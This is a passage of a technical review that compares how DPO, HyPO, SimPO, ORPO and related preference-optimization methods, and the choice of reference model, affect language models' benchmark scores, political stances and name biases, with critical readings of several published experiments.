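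Whether DPO stops too early depends on what the pair represents. If the chosen response is plainly better, the model should end up preferring it. If the pair records one vote on a question that divides people, easing the push toward the chosen response is how DPO balances the raters against the reference model. Calling that premature assumes that the reference model's odds deserve no weight.

Their correction, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref with the larger of Δ_ref and zero. It keeps the reference model's odds when they favour the chosen response and ignores them otherwise. With divided raters, this weakens the reference model's influence without removing it. In the example with reference odds of 1 to 100 against A, HyPO sets the reference term to zero when a rater chooses A but keeps it when a rater chooses B. Minimizing the average loss at β = 0.1 then gives these shares:

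| A's share at β = 0.1, reference odds of 1 to 100 | 50% prefer A | 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0% | 36.6% |
| HyPO | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| Uniform reference | 50% | 98.3% |

When raters split evenly between two responses, a model trained with HyPO ends up with half the reference model's log-odds, whatever the value of β. If the reference model favors one response by 100 to 1, the trained model favors it by 10 to 1.

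To test the correction by itself, Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of the same Llama 3 SFT model with 8 billion parameters, one with DPO and one with HyPO, with all other settings the same. The chosen response was more probable than the rejected one in 60.4% of pairs with HyPO, compared with 55.9% with DPO, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 28.8, compared with 24.3. Adding a term to DPO that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses produced smaller gains, to 56.3% and 26.1.

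HyPO's headline result, an average improvement of 41.2% over DPO across several models and benchmarks, includes two further changes. The full version uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and requires the chosen response to lead by an extra fixed margin. It scored 34.7 on the Llama 3 SFT model, so the correction alone accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained. Performance also fell on some tasks. On grade-school mathematics, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 dropped from 74.8% to 70.3% after the full version of HyPO, compared with 73.5% after DPO.

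Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could amplify bad labels. If a rater mistakenly rejects a response that the reference model correctly favors, DPO trains less strongly on the wrong label. HyPO doesn't make this reduction, because it discards the part of the reference model's prior that could correct the rater.

### Using a different reference model

Changing β cannot fully isolate the effect of the reference model, because a smaller β lets training push the odds further even when the loss has no reference. A cleaner test is to replace the reference model and keep the starting model the same. Liu and colleagues did this with two stronger models: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2 by itself, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best score over all values of β.

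| Starting model (score before DPO) | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7.57) | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 (8.50) | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

With the same starting point and preference pairs, Mistral's best score ranged from 15.37 to 20.25 depending on the reference model. Tulu 2 never regained its original score with Mistral Instruct as the reference, and it broke down at β = 0.1 and below.

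With Mistral Instruct as the reference model and β = 10, Mistral's score rose from 7.57 to 18.74. At that β, even a 90:10 preference adds only 0.22 nats to the target's log-odds, so ordinary DPO would hardly move the model from its reference. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the new reference model. On pairs where Mistral's odds for the chosen response were lower than the reference model's, the loss pushed them up. On pairs where its log-odds were already half a nat higher, w was below 1%. The best β for this reference was 1, a hundred times the best value when Mistral was its own reference.

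A stronger reference model does not always give better results. Llama 3 70B was by far the stronger of the two reference models, but it helped Mistral less than Mistral did as its own reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model must be similar to the model being trained. Mistral and Mistral Instruct come from the same pretrained model, and Tulu 2 and Llama 3 belong to the same family. Four combinations are too few to establish this explanation. Tulu 2 and Llama 3 also fit it poorly, because they split text into tokens differently and come from different pretraining runs.

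These experiments measured answer quality, so they don't show whether the reference model's political or moral stances also carried over. But a developer who borrows a reference model because it writes well would also put its leanings into the target.

### Guides and references that have lost something

In another trial, Liu and colleagues took the Mistral model that DPO had produced at β = 0.01 and used it as the reference for a second run, which started again from the SFT model. The best result, at β = 1, was 16.75, slightly above the reference model's 16.24. The formula for the target explains why the difference was so small, since the two runs together have the same target as a single run at β = 0.0099. The SFT model had scored 7.57, so the second run reached the level of its new reference without starting from it.

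Pan, Shen and colleagues turned this design into a method called Pre-DPO (2025). They train a model once with DPO or SimPO, then train the initial model again with the first result as a guiding reference. They report better scores than with DPO or SimPO alone, which they explain by the reference model's effect on how much each pair counts. When a model is its own reference, w begins at one half for every pair. With a guide, w begins above one half on pairs where the first run moved toward the chosen response and below one half where it moved away. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run could learn from and less to pairs that it could not fit, including any that express a minority's view.

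Cha and Cho studied reference models that have lost some of the behaviour their developers want. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, training the small model to imitate the large one's output, and then run preference optimization on the small model. Distillation can drop responses that the large model gave only rarely. In experiments with artificial distributions and small language models, Cha and Cho compared this order with the reverse, in which preference optimization comes first. Models distilled first ended with lower rewards and were worse at the desired behaviour, even when the preference signal was strong.

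This result fits the formula for the target, but distilling first changes the starting point as well as the reference model. If a model shows some behaviour only once in 100,000 responses, the reward model almost never scores that behaviour during reinforcement learning, which would hold back training even without a KL penalty. If SFT or distillation has nearly erased a stance, its rarity in the samples and the KL penalty would both make it harder to restore.

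### Following a lean through training

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tried to stop DPO from absorbing biases that raters share. They measured which kinds of names a model signs its answers with, a much simpler bias than a political stance. They took about 7,200 pairs from UltraFeedback and signed most of the responses with first names typical of women or men and of Black or white Americans. They then simulated 60 raters with known biases, who on average favoured woman-coded and Black-coded names.

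The team tuned each SFT model on answers signed with randomly drawn names, so that it would start close to balanced between the kinds of name, and used it as both the starting point and the reference for DPO. After training, they asked the models to sign their answers to 300 new prompts and calculated the share of probability on each kind of name. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share on woman-coded names rose from 0.465 under the reference model to 0.967 after DPO at β = 0.1.

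Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) gives the raters' bias its own place in the loss:

−ln σ( u + θ · d )

Here u is the usual difference in implicit rewards, and d is 1 if only the chosen response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 if both or neither do. The parameter θ is learned during training, with either one value for all raters or a separate value for each. If raters choose responses only because the signatures are woman-coded, θ can account for their choices and the language model doesn't have to change. With BA-DPO, the rate for woman-coded names was 0.49.

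Ferrara and colleagues present the 0.49 as a sign that a reference model passes on its lean, so the debiased model returns to the reference model's rate rather than to an even 0.50. The number is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It is above the reference model's 0.465 because about 5% of the shift caused by DPO remained. The reference model leaned slightly toward men's names and the raters leaned toward women's, and the two leans happened to almost cancel. For Black-coded names, both leans were in the same direction, and the rate rose from 0.521 in the reference model to about 0.555, further from an even split. A reference lean of three or four percentage points is also small, and the team trained each reference model only once.

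Their mathematical argument is stronger. Suppose two copies of the same answer are signed Emily and Greg. A rater's vote depends on the sum of the reward for a woman's name and that rater's bias toward women's names. If the reward goes up by some amount and every rater's bias goes down by the same amount, the predicted votes don't change. So any number of votes can show only how the raters differ from one another, not whether they share a bias or a woman's name really makes an answer better.

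The BA-DPO loss therefore does not determine the rate of women's names. In these runs, the start of training did. The implicit rewards and θ both began at zero, and θ had a much higher learning rate, so it absorbed most of the shared bias before the language model changed much. When the team assigned votes to raters at random and gave each rater a separate θ, these parameters learned too slowly. In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the rate of women's names then reached 0.85, compared with 0.55 for a single shared θ. Under BA-DPO, the language model keeps the reference model's lean largely because training starts from the reference model, although the reference model also appears in the loss.

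A further experiment measured how close DPO training gets to a known target. The team started with the small Qwen model after ordinary DPO, when it gave women's names 0.96 of the probability, and had it answer new prompts. They made pairs of identical answers with different signatures, included each pair in both orders so that neither name was preferred overall, and added a constant to the loss that should have returned the probability of women's names to 0.50. With this constant, the log-odds should have shifted by 3.39 nats for women's names and 5.06 for Black-coded names. After 1,000 steps, they had shifted by 2.24 and 3.68 nats, about two thirds to three quarters of the way, and the model still gave women's names 0.74 of the probability.

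The original DPO runs had also stopped short of the target. In votes on pairs that differed only in the name, the simulated raters favoured women's names by 0.95 in log-odds, so at β = 0.1 the target lies about 9.5 nats from the reference model. The small model moved roughly 3.3 nats. For Black-coded names, the target was about 7 nats away and the model moved roughly 4.6. These estimates are rough because they come from rates averaged over prompts. In both cases, the shortfall leaves the SFT model with more influence than the formula for the target gives it.

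When the team increased the constant to compensate for the shortfall, the rates were 0.50 for women's names and 0.47 for Black-coded names, averaged over three runs. They reached rates near 0.3 and 0.7 in the same way. A developer who can measure a bias can therefore choose its level instead of inheriting it, at least for an attribute as simple as a name. Ferrara and colleagues note that the attribute must be declared in advance and recognizable from the response. When they declared only the gender of the names, the bias toward Black-coded names remained almost complete.

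Even with names, a model's probabilities can differ from its sampled answers. The small reference model split its probability almost evenly, with 0.52 for Black-coded names. But when Ferrara and colleagues sampled its answers with common settings that favour more probable tokens, 79% of the signatures had a Black-coded name. A test of inherited stances would need to report both the model's probabilities and the sampling settings.

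## Experiments that track a model's stances through training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured models' stances on topics such as abortion and immigration at intervals through SFT and preference optimization. It compared PPO and DPO, which use a reference model, with SimPO, which does not. This is the closest there is to a direct test of whether the reference model shapes the values a model learns, although every run started from the SFT model, which was also the reference model in the PPO and DPO runs.

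### How the study measures a stance

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. The team used GPT-4o to reword statements as questions and to remove purely factual questions. The resulting test set, V-PRISM, has 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty. Most of the prompt writers live in the United States, Britain or elsewhere in Europe, so the topics reflect debates in those countries.

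The model answered every question five times at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The team used GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels, so an answer could count as 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral. The model's stance distribution on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the topic's 250 answers. As a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 25,000 answers and matched GPT-4o's label on 93% of them.

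Drift magnitude is the change in the share of answers that take a given stance over a stage of training. If neutral answers rise from 30% to 68%, the drift is 0.38. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes close to its highest or lowest value. With only 50 questions per topic, a drift of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

### Supervised fine-tuning moves stances quickly

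Bhatia and colleagues began with four pretrained models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They tuned each on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote.

The two datasets had different effects. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but increased support by 0.15. Averaged over the 11 topics, WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.41 in both Llama models and by 0.34 in the smaller Qwen model. Alpaca raised support by 0.07 to 0.08 in the same three models. Most of the WildChat drifts were complete within the first 9% of training. The team saved its first checkpoint at roughly that point, so the drifts may have finished even sooner.

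The likely cause is the content of the answers. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, while 67% of the Alpaca examples express support. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, and the stances in their examples were incidental.

SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on abortion by 0.73, so the later reference model's stance on that issue came mostly from the SFT data rather than pretraining. SFT on Alpaca left more of the pretrained model's stances in place. A neutral answer doesn't prove that the model has lost its lean, and *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training can leave a model's partisan structure intact.

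### Standard preference data

The team next trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They conclude that preference optimization caused little or no drift.

They attribute this to how little information the pairs contain about stances. They classified the chosen and rejected responses the same way as the models' answers and measured the distance between the two stance distributions in each pair. This distance, or stance gap, is zero if the two responses take the same position and 1.41 if one fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. In both datasets, the gap was very small for most pairs. For example, a rater who picks the clearer of two essays in favour of immigration gives no information about whether the model should favour immigration.

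The explanation is sensible, but the published numbers fit it only for DPO. For the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat, the table compares the rise in support from training on UltraFeedback with the rise from training on artificial pairs, in which the chosen response always supports the topic and the rejected one opposes it.

| Change in support | PPO: UltraFeedback | PPO: artificial pairs | DPO: UltraFeedback | DPO: artificial pairs | SimPO: UltraFeedback | SimPO: artificial pairs |
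|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

A drift of 0.27 is hard to call minimal. On climate change, SimPO lowered the neutral share by 0.24, which undid nearly all of the 0.25 that SFT on WildChat had added. The text also describes DPO as causing slightly more change than the other two methods, but on these topics the largest drifts came from SimPO and PPO.

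A small stance gap does not seem to be the only reason for small drifts. The artificial pairs have a larger gap than UltraFeedback's, but PPO moved less on them than on UltraFeedback for all three topics, and SimPO moved slightly less for two. Shorter training may partly explain this. With 32 pairs per step and three passes through the data, UltraFeedback provides about 5,700 steps and the artificial dataset fewer than 900.

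UltraFeedback may also favour taking a side. The neutral share fell under all three methods on all three topics, by 0.05 to 0.24. The raters scored responses partly on helpfulness and instruction following, so they could easily have preferred a direct answer to a refusal to give an opinion. Even a slight preference could shift a model's stances if it recurred across thousands of pairs. The stance gap would not show such a preference, because it measures the size of each difference but not its direction.

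### Pairs with opposed stances

For the artificial dataset, Bhatia and colleagues selected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They instructed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to answer each prompt once as a strong supporter of a position and once as a strong opponent. They marked every supporting response as chosen in one set of runs and reversed the labels in the other. The text is identical in both sets, so any difference between the resulting models must come from the labels.

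The next table averages the drift toward the chosen stance over all 11 topics, for the two models whose SFT data came from WildChat.

| Model | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

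PPO barely changed these models' stances. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's KL penalty and report that a smaller β allowed larger drifts, as the formula for the target predicts.

They describe DPO as strengthening stances that the SFT model already holds and shifting it only partway toward others. The Qwen averages fit this description, since the drift toward support was about twice the drift toward opposition, but the Llama averages do not. On abortion, opposing responses made up at most about 10% of the Llama model's answers before DPO and over 90% afterwards. When the labels favoured support, the drift toward it was slightly smaller, at 0.84 compared with 0.90 toward opposition. DPO at β = 0.1 can therefore overturn a stance learned in SFT if the data consistently favour the opposite one.

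The study's main example is immigration in the Llama model. When the labels favoured support, DPO raised support by 0.53. When they favoured opposition, the appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06, although the text gives 0.46 as the change in support. According to the text, opposition did not become the dominant stance, but the appendix figures imply that opposing answers reached at least 48%. Neutral answers could have remained more common only if support had started at 10% or less, which contradicts the description of support as already substantial.

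Some topics are also poor tests because the labels don't match the classifier's categories. For family values, the opposing responses defend traditional families, but GPT-4o judged whether answers support or oppose "family and relationship values", so it could easily count praise of traditional marriage as support. When the labels favoured the opposing responses, DPO raised both support (by 0.18) and opposition (by 0.20) in the Llama model. The averages in the table therefore probably understate how far DPO moved the models.

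PPO's drifts are not small throughout the appendix either. In another set of results, PPO raised opposition by 0.54 on economic policy and by 0.42 on climate change, where DPO raised it by only 0.11. These results come from a model that already took sides more often. On abortion, at least 16% of its answers were opposed and fewer than 40% were neutral, compared with at least 85% neutral in the WildChat-tuned Llama model. PPO learns only from responses the model itself generates, so it had more opposing answers to reinforce. If this explanation is right, PPO's small drifts in the WildChat models came partly from the starting point and not only from the penalty. However, the paper prints the same drift magnitudes for two different models here, so at least one set must be a mistake.

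### What the DPO loss can explain

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference between familiar and unfamiliar stances to DPO's gradient, which sets the direction and strength of each training step. They say the gradient is strongest when the SFT model already gives the chosen response a high probability.

The weight w, which sets how strongly the loss pushes on each pair, does not depend on which response the SFT model preferred. It starts at one half for every pair and later depends only on how far the odds have moved from the reference model's. The rest of the gradient, if anything, tends to favour improbable responses. When the loss raises a token's log-probability, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a rare token gets a stronger push than a common one.

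A simpler explanation is that equal changes in log-odds produce unequal changes in probability. Adding 2 nats to the log-odds raises a stance from 40% of answers to 83%, but raises one from 5% to only 28%. DPO could therefore shift the log-odds of both stances equally and still appear to amplify the familiar one and only partly instill the rare one. The formula for the target has the same property.

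However, the experiment cannot test that formula, because every label in a run favoured the same side and no reference odds can offset unanimous labels. The final stance shares show how far training got before it ended, not where DPO would settle if raters disagreed.

The study also describes the effect of β in DPO backwards. It says a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference and produces less drift, and it cites an experiment with different values as confirmation. In DPO, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference, and Liu, Liu and Cohan found more reversed rankings at smaller values. Slower early training is unlikely to explain the claim. A small β could cause it by shrinking the gradient, but the team used Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels such scaling. The claim may be a slip, especially since the study describes β correctly for PPO.

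### Why SimPO moved so little

On the artificial pairs, SimPO, which has no reference model in its loss, moved the models' stances much less than DPO did. If the reference model in the loss were the main thing keeping stances in place, SimPO should have moved them further. Taken at face value, this means a model can keep most of its old stances without a reference model in the loss, simply because training starts from the model that holds them.

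SimPO's runs with reversed labels show the influence of the starting point more clearly. When the labels favoured opposition, opposing answers hardly increased in either model. Support fell on some topics, including gender and LGBTQ+ identity, where it dropped by 0.15 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. Neutral answers, which the models had learned from WildChat, replaced it. The dataset was designed without neutral responses, so the loss did not directly train the models to produce more of them.

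The SimPO loss cannot easily explain why support rose so much more than opposition. Suppose the SFT model gives supporting responses an average log-probability 0.2 nats per token higher than opposing ones. At the study's settings, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the weight on a pair is 0.52 when the supporting response is chosen and 0.71 when the opposing one is. SimPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that go against the SFT model's existing preference, yet opposition barely rose.

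The comparison with DPO is much weaker evidence, because the learning rates differed. Bhatia and colleagues used 0.00001 for DPO and 0.0000005 for SimPO and PPO. With the Adam optimizer, the typical change to a model's weights at each step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the weights could move up to 20 times as far under DPO in the same number of steps. Meng and colleagues had already named a small learning rate as one reason SimPO models stay close to their starting point.

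SimPO training also seems to have ended before the models' stances finished shifting. On abortion, where SimPO moved both models furthest, support came close to its peak only after 90% of training in Llama and at the end in Qwen. DPO reached the same stage about halfway through training. More steps or a higher learning rate might have produced much larger drifts with SimPO. But a high learning rate cannot fully explain DPO's drifts, since DPO used the same rate on UltraFeedback and moved support by at most 0.07 on the three topics above.

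Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO's margin γ keeps its drifts small, but when they varied γ, the drifts stayed largely the same. The two losses also differ in the division by length, which the study did not vary separately. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same learning rate, or train each until it reached the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

Even then, changing the method would change several things at once. A cleaner test would start DPO from the WildChat version of a model and use the Alpaca version as the reference model. The team already had both versions, since it had tuned each pretrained model on both datasets. If the reference model pulls the trained model's stances toward its own through DPO's target, neutral answers would be less common in this test than with the WildChat version as reference.

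### Divided labels and later studies

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced the disagreement that the artificial pairs lacked by using multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, including 200 on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. A language model wrote 25 paraphrases of each question in the training set. The team then built 11 training sets in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

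SFT on these sets produced 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding answers that matched neither party's majority, the share that matched the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 99% across the versions. The team then trained every version again on every mixture, using several methods.

A second round of SFT could erase the earlier lean. All 11 versions became evenly balanced when Democratic answers made up between 40% and 60% of the new data. With DPO, a balanced dataset left each version close to where it had started. The most partisan versions became evenly balanced only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party.

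The formula predicts this pattern if the reference model was the SFT version that DPO started from, as is usual. When the labels are evenly divided, the target odds equal the reference odds, so the model starts at its target and the pushes in the two directions cancel. A stronger initial lean takes a larger opposing majority to reverse, which the formula also predicts. Each answer is a single option number, so length and wording do not complicate the comparison as they do with essays.

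SFT and DPO began from the same partisan models, but only DPO preserved their lean. SFT's loss has a balanced target of its own, whereas under DPO with balanced labels, removing the lean would not lower the loss. This is better evidence than anything in *Value Drifts* that the target, rather than the starting point, explains why the lean survived, though SFT and DPO differ in more than the reference model. A run with SimPO would help, because its target for an evenly divided question is an even split. If SimPO also left the partisan models unchanged, the starting point would be the more likely cause.

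Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards. For some of the partisan models, no mixture restored an even balance when training included GRPO. They point out that if nearly every sampled answer is the same, the rewards hardly differ and the model has little to learn from, so its existing lean limits what it can learn.

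A model's earlier political lean could also return after later training had reversed it. In the three-stage runs, the team took models that had started out Republican and ended up Democratic, and fine-tuned them on Republican answers. On average, 83% of their Democratic answers became Republican, compared with 28% for models that had been Democratic at both points. A balanced or reversed score at the end of training can therefore hide differences in how models respond to further training.

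Multiple-choice answers are a narrow test, because a model that picks the Republican option in a survey may not argue for it in an essay. The lean extended to survey questions outside the training set, but more weakly. DPO also exaggerated the majority in the data, as expected with a small β. SFT did too, although ideally it would reproduce the mixture, so real training can depart from its target even on one-token answers.

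*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) indirectly supports the finding in *Value Drifts* that SFT can account for most of training's effect. The support is indirect because the study measured how far people's attitudes changed after reading a model's text, not the model's own stance. SFT on persuasive arguments increased the attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with a model tuned only on conspiracy material. A further stage of preference optimization added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

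A political lean can also pass between models through data that contain no opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues had their partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard benchmarks, including one of grade-school mathematics, and trained smaller "student" models to imitate the answers. In every combination they tried, students of models with opposite leans differed from each other in the same direction as their teachers did.

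## Experiments on training without a reference model

SimPO and ORPO attracted attention in 2024 because they did well on chat benchmarks without a reference model. This approach, if it works, gives developers a practical way to remove the reference model's odds from the training target. If training goes wrong, developers need something else to limit how far the model changes, and that substitute may also preserve the model's earlier leanings.

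### The benchmark gains of 2024

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with other methods on four starting models. Two were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models that the team had put through SFT themselves, and the other two were the Instruct releases of the same families. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, with Arena-Hard scores in brackets. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions, and its scores are not corrected for length.

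| Starting model | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, own SFT | 8.4 (1.3) | 15.1 (10.4) | 14.7 (7.0) | 21.5 (16.6) |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.1 (12.6) | 26.8 (16.3) | 24.5 (20.8) | 32.1 (21.0) |
| Llama 3, own SFT | 6.2 (3.3) | 18.2 (15.9) | 12.2 (10.8) | 22.0 (23.4) |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 26.0 (22.3) | 40.3 (32.6) | 28.5 (25.8) | 44.7 (33.8) |

SimPO beat DPO in every row on both benchmarks. It also took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation.

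ORPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval in all four rows, even though it started from the SFT models, which worked better than starting from the pretrained ones. CPO, the reference-free method from machine translation, also scored below DPO in all four. Dropping the reference model therefore cannot be the whole reason for SimPO's lead.

ORPO had earlier looked better than DPO because it outscored Zephyr, a chat model trained from Mistral with DPO at β = 0.1. Liu, Liu and Cohan reversed that result by tuning β. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored 13.4 and ORPO 14.7, but the DPO model they trained at β = 0.01 scored 16.25. They took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard instead of training the model themselves, though Meng and colleagues got the same 14.7 in a similar setup.

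### Where SimPO's lead comes from

SimPO also divides the reward by length and adds a margin. Meng and colleagues tested these parts separately on the two Mistral models, using AlpacaEval scores to measure how much each contributed.

| Method | Reference model | Division by length | Margin | Mistral, own SFT | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO, divided by length | yes | yes | no | 21.0 | 21.7 |
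| SimPO without margin | no | yes | no | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without division by length | no | no | yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

The second and third rows differ mainly in the reference model. The version with a reference scored 4.2 points higher on the first Mistral model but 9.2 points lower on Mistral Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the data. The chosen responses in the first dataset were often longer than the rejected ones, so dividing by length helped DPO there, while the lengths in the second dataset were similar. Similar lengths do not explain why dividing by length lowered DPO's score on Mistral Instruct by five points. Whether a reference model improves the answers seems to depend on the starting model and the preference pairs.

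Dropping both the reference model and the division by length hurt both Mistral models. Liu and colleagues found a similar result when they removed the reference terms from the DPO loss without replacing them. At its best β, this version scored 12.84 and its answers averaged 744 tokens, compared with 16.25 and 359 tokens for DPO.

The best β for the reference-free loss was 100, ten thousand times the best value for DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the resulting high entropy helps to prevent degenerate text. Such a large β also makes the model learn almost entirely from pairs that it still ranks wrongly. A pair's weight is σ(−5), or 0.7%, if the chosen response's log-probability is 0.05 nats higher than the rejected one's, and 99.3% if it is 0.05 nats lower. Many of the wrongly ranked pairs have a long chosen response, and raising its probability could easily teach the model to write longer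 answers.

Liu and colleagues also tried using the SFT model's probability for a response, computed without the prompt, as the reference. This probability can reflect whether the text is fluent but not whether it is relevant to the prompt. The model trained with this reference scored 13.63, so most of DPO's advantage over the reference-free loss came from conditioning the reference on the prompt.

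When Meng and colleagues ranked Llama 3 Instruct's responses with a stronger reward model, DPO's length-corrected score rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and SimPO's from 44.7 to 53.7. Without the length correction, both methods scored 47.5 with the new rankings. Changing the reward model improved DPO's length-corrected score by more than switching from DPO to SimPO had under the original rankings.

### How far SimPO moves from its starting model

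Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained and the initial Mistral model on held-out chosen responses and described it as "reasonably small". A larger β reduced the divergence under both DPO and SimPO, but more so under DPO.

SimPO's β can limit how far the model moves, even though it isn't a penalty weight. A pair's weight in the gradient falls to one half when the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β, and it keeps falling as this gap grows. A larger β lets the model meet the same margin γ with a smaller gap. But at γ = 1 and β = 2, the gap at one half is 0.5 nats per token, or 100 nats for 200-token responses, so the loss permits very large changes in the odds between responses.

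The measurement can also miss changes in what the trained model writes, because it uses only the chosen responses, which someone else's model wrote in this setup. A model could keep similar probabilities along those responses while often writing something the initial model would rarely have written. The RLHF penalty would count that change because it averages over the trained model's own responses.

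The small learning rate has the most direct support of the explanations Meng and colleagues give for why SimPO stays close to its starting point. After users complained that the released SimPO model had lost skills, the team trained Llama 3 Instruct again at lower rates. The table gives the rates in millionths, so 0.5 means 0.0000005. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Learning rate (millionths) | AlpacaEval 2 | Grade-school mathematics | MMLU |
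|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.4 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.5 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1.0 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0 millionths raised the chat score by 9.1 points and lowered the mathematics score by 19.6. The loss function was the same in every run, so SimPO preserved the model's skills only when the developer chose small enough steps. SimPO barely moved stances in the *Value Drifts* experiments at the same rate of 0.5 millionths, which is another reason to doubt that those small drifts are a general property of the method.

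By contrast, SimPO raised the chat scores of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, without harming its mathematics or general knowledge, and the learning rate made little difference. Meng and colleagues do not know why the two models differ, so a learning rate that is safe for one model cannot be assumed to be safe for another.

### Losses in mathematics

The four starting models from the first comparison were also tested on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The learning-rate table uses a different version of the test, so its scores are not comparable with these.

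| Starting model | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, own SFT | 28.1 | 21.8 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3, own SFT | 46.3 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

SimPO lowered the math score in every row, and DPO did too, though only slightly for Mistral Instruct, so having a reference model in the loss did not reliably preserve mathematical skill. By contrast, MMLU scores fell by less than 1.5 points under SimPO. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose in all four rows, including by 14 points for the Llama 3 model with the team's own SFT.

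ORPO preserved mathematical ability best overall, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its imitation term. When they added a similar term to SimPO on Llama 3 Instruct with the improved labels, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 53.7 to 41.4.

In that experiment, the chosen responses were the initial model's best outputs, so imitating them pulls the trained model back toward the initial model, much as a KL penalty would. A developer who adds imitation to preserve skills may therefore restore the initial model's influence without putting a reference model in the loss.

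### The margin, and a loss without settings

SimPO has no reference model to store, but it adds a margin that has to be tuned. Meng and colleagues found that the best margin ranged from 0.3 for Mistral Instruct to 1.6 for the Mistral model with their own supervised fine-tuning. Removing the margin lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.2 points for Mistral Instruct and by 4.7 points for the other model.

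*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that SimPO's performance varies strongly with the margin and that the best margin differs between models. The comparison uses MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10. Meng and colleagues had found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that small differences on it may be due to chance. Removing the margin has an uneven effect on AlpacaEval scores, which is better evidence of the same problem.

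SimPER, the replacement that Xiao, Yuan and colleagues propose, has neither a margin nor a β. With p(y) as the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, its loss is

−p(chosen) + p(rejected)

"SimPER: A Minimalist Approach to Preference Alignment without Hyperparameters" reports gains of up to 5.7 points over earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2. The probability of the chosen responses also fell less during training with SimPER than with SimPO. Chosen and rejected responses share many tokens, so strongly reducing the probability of the rejected response can make the chosen one less probable too. In mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single digit, this could make the model less likely to produce the steps that both get right.

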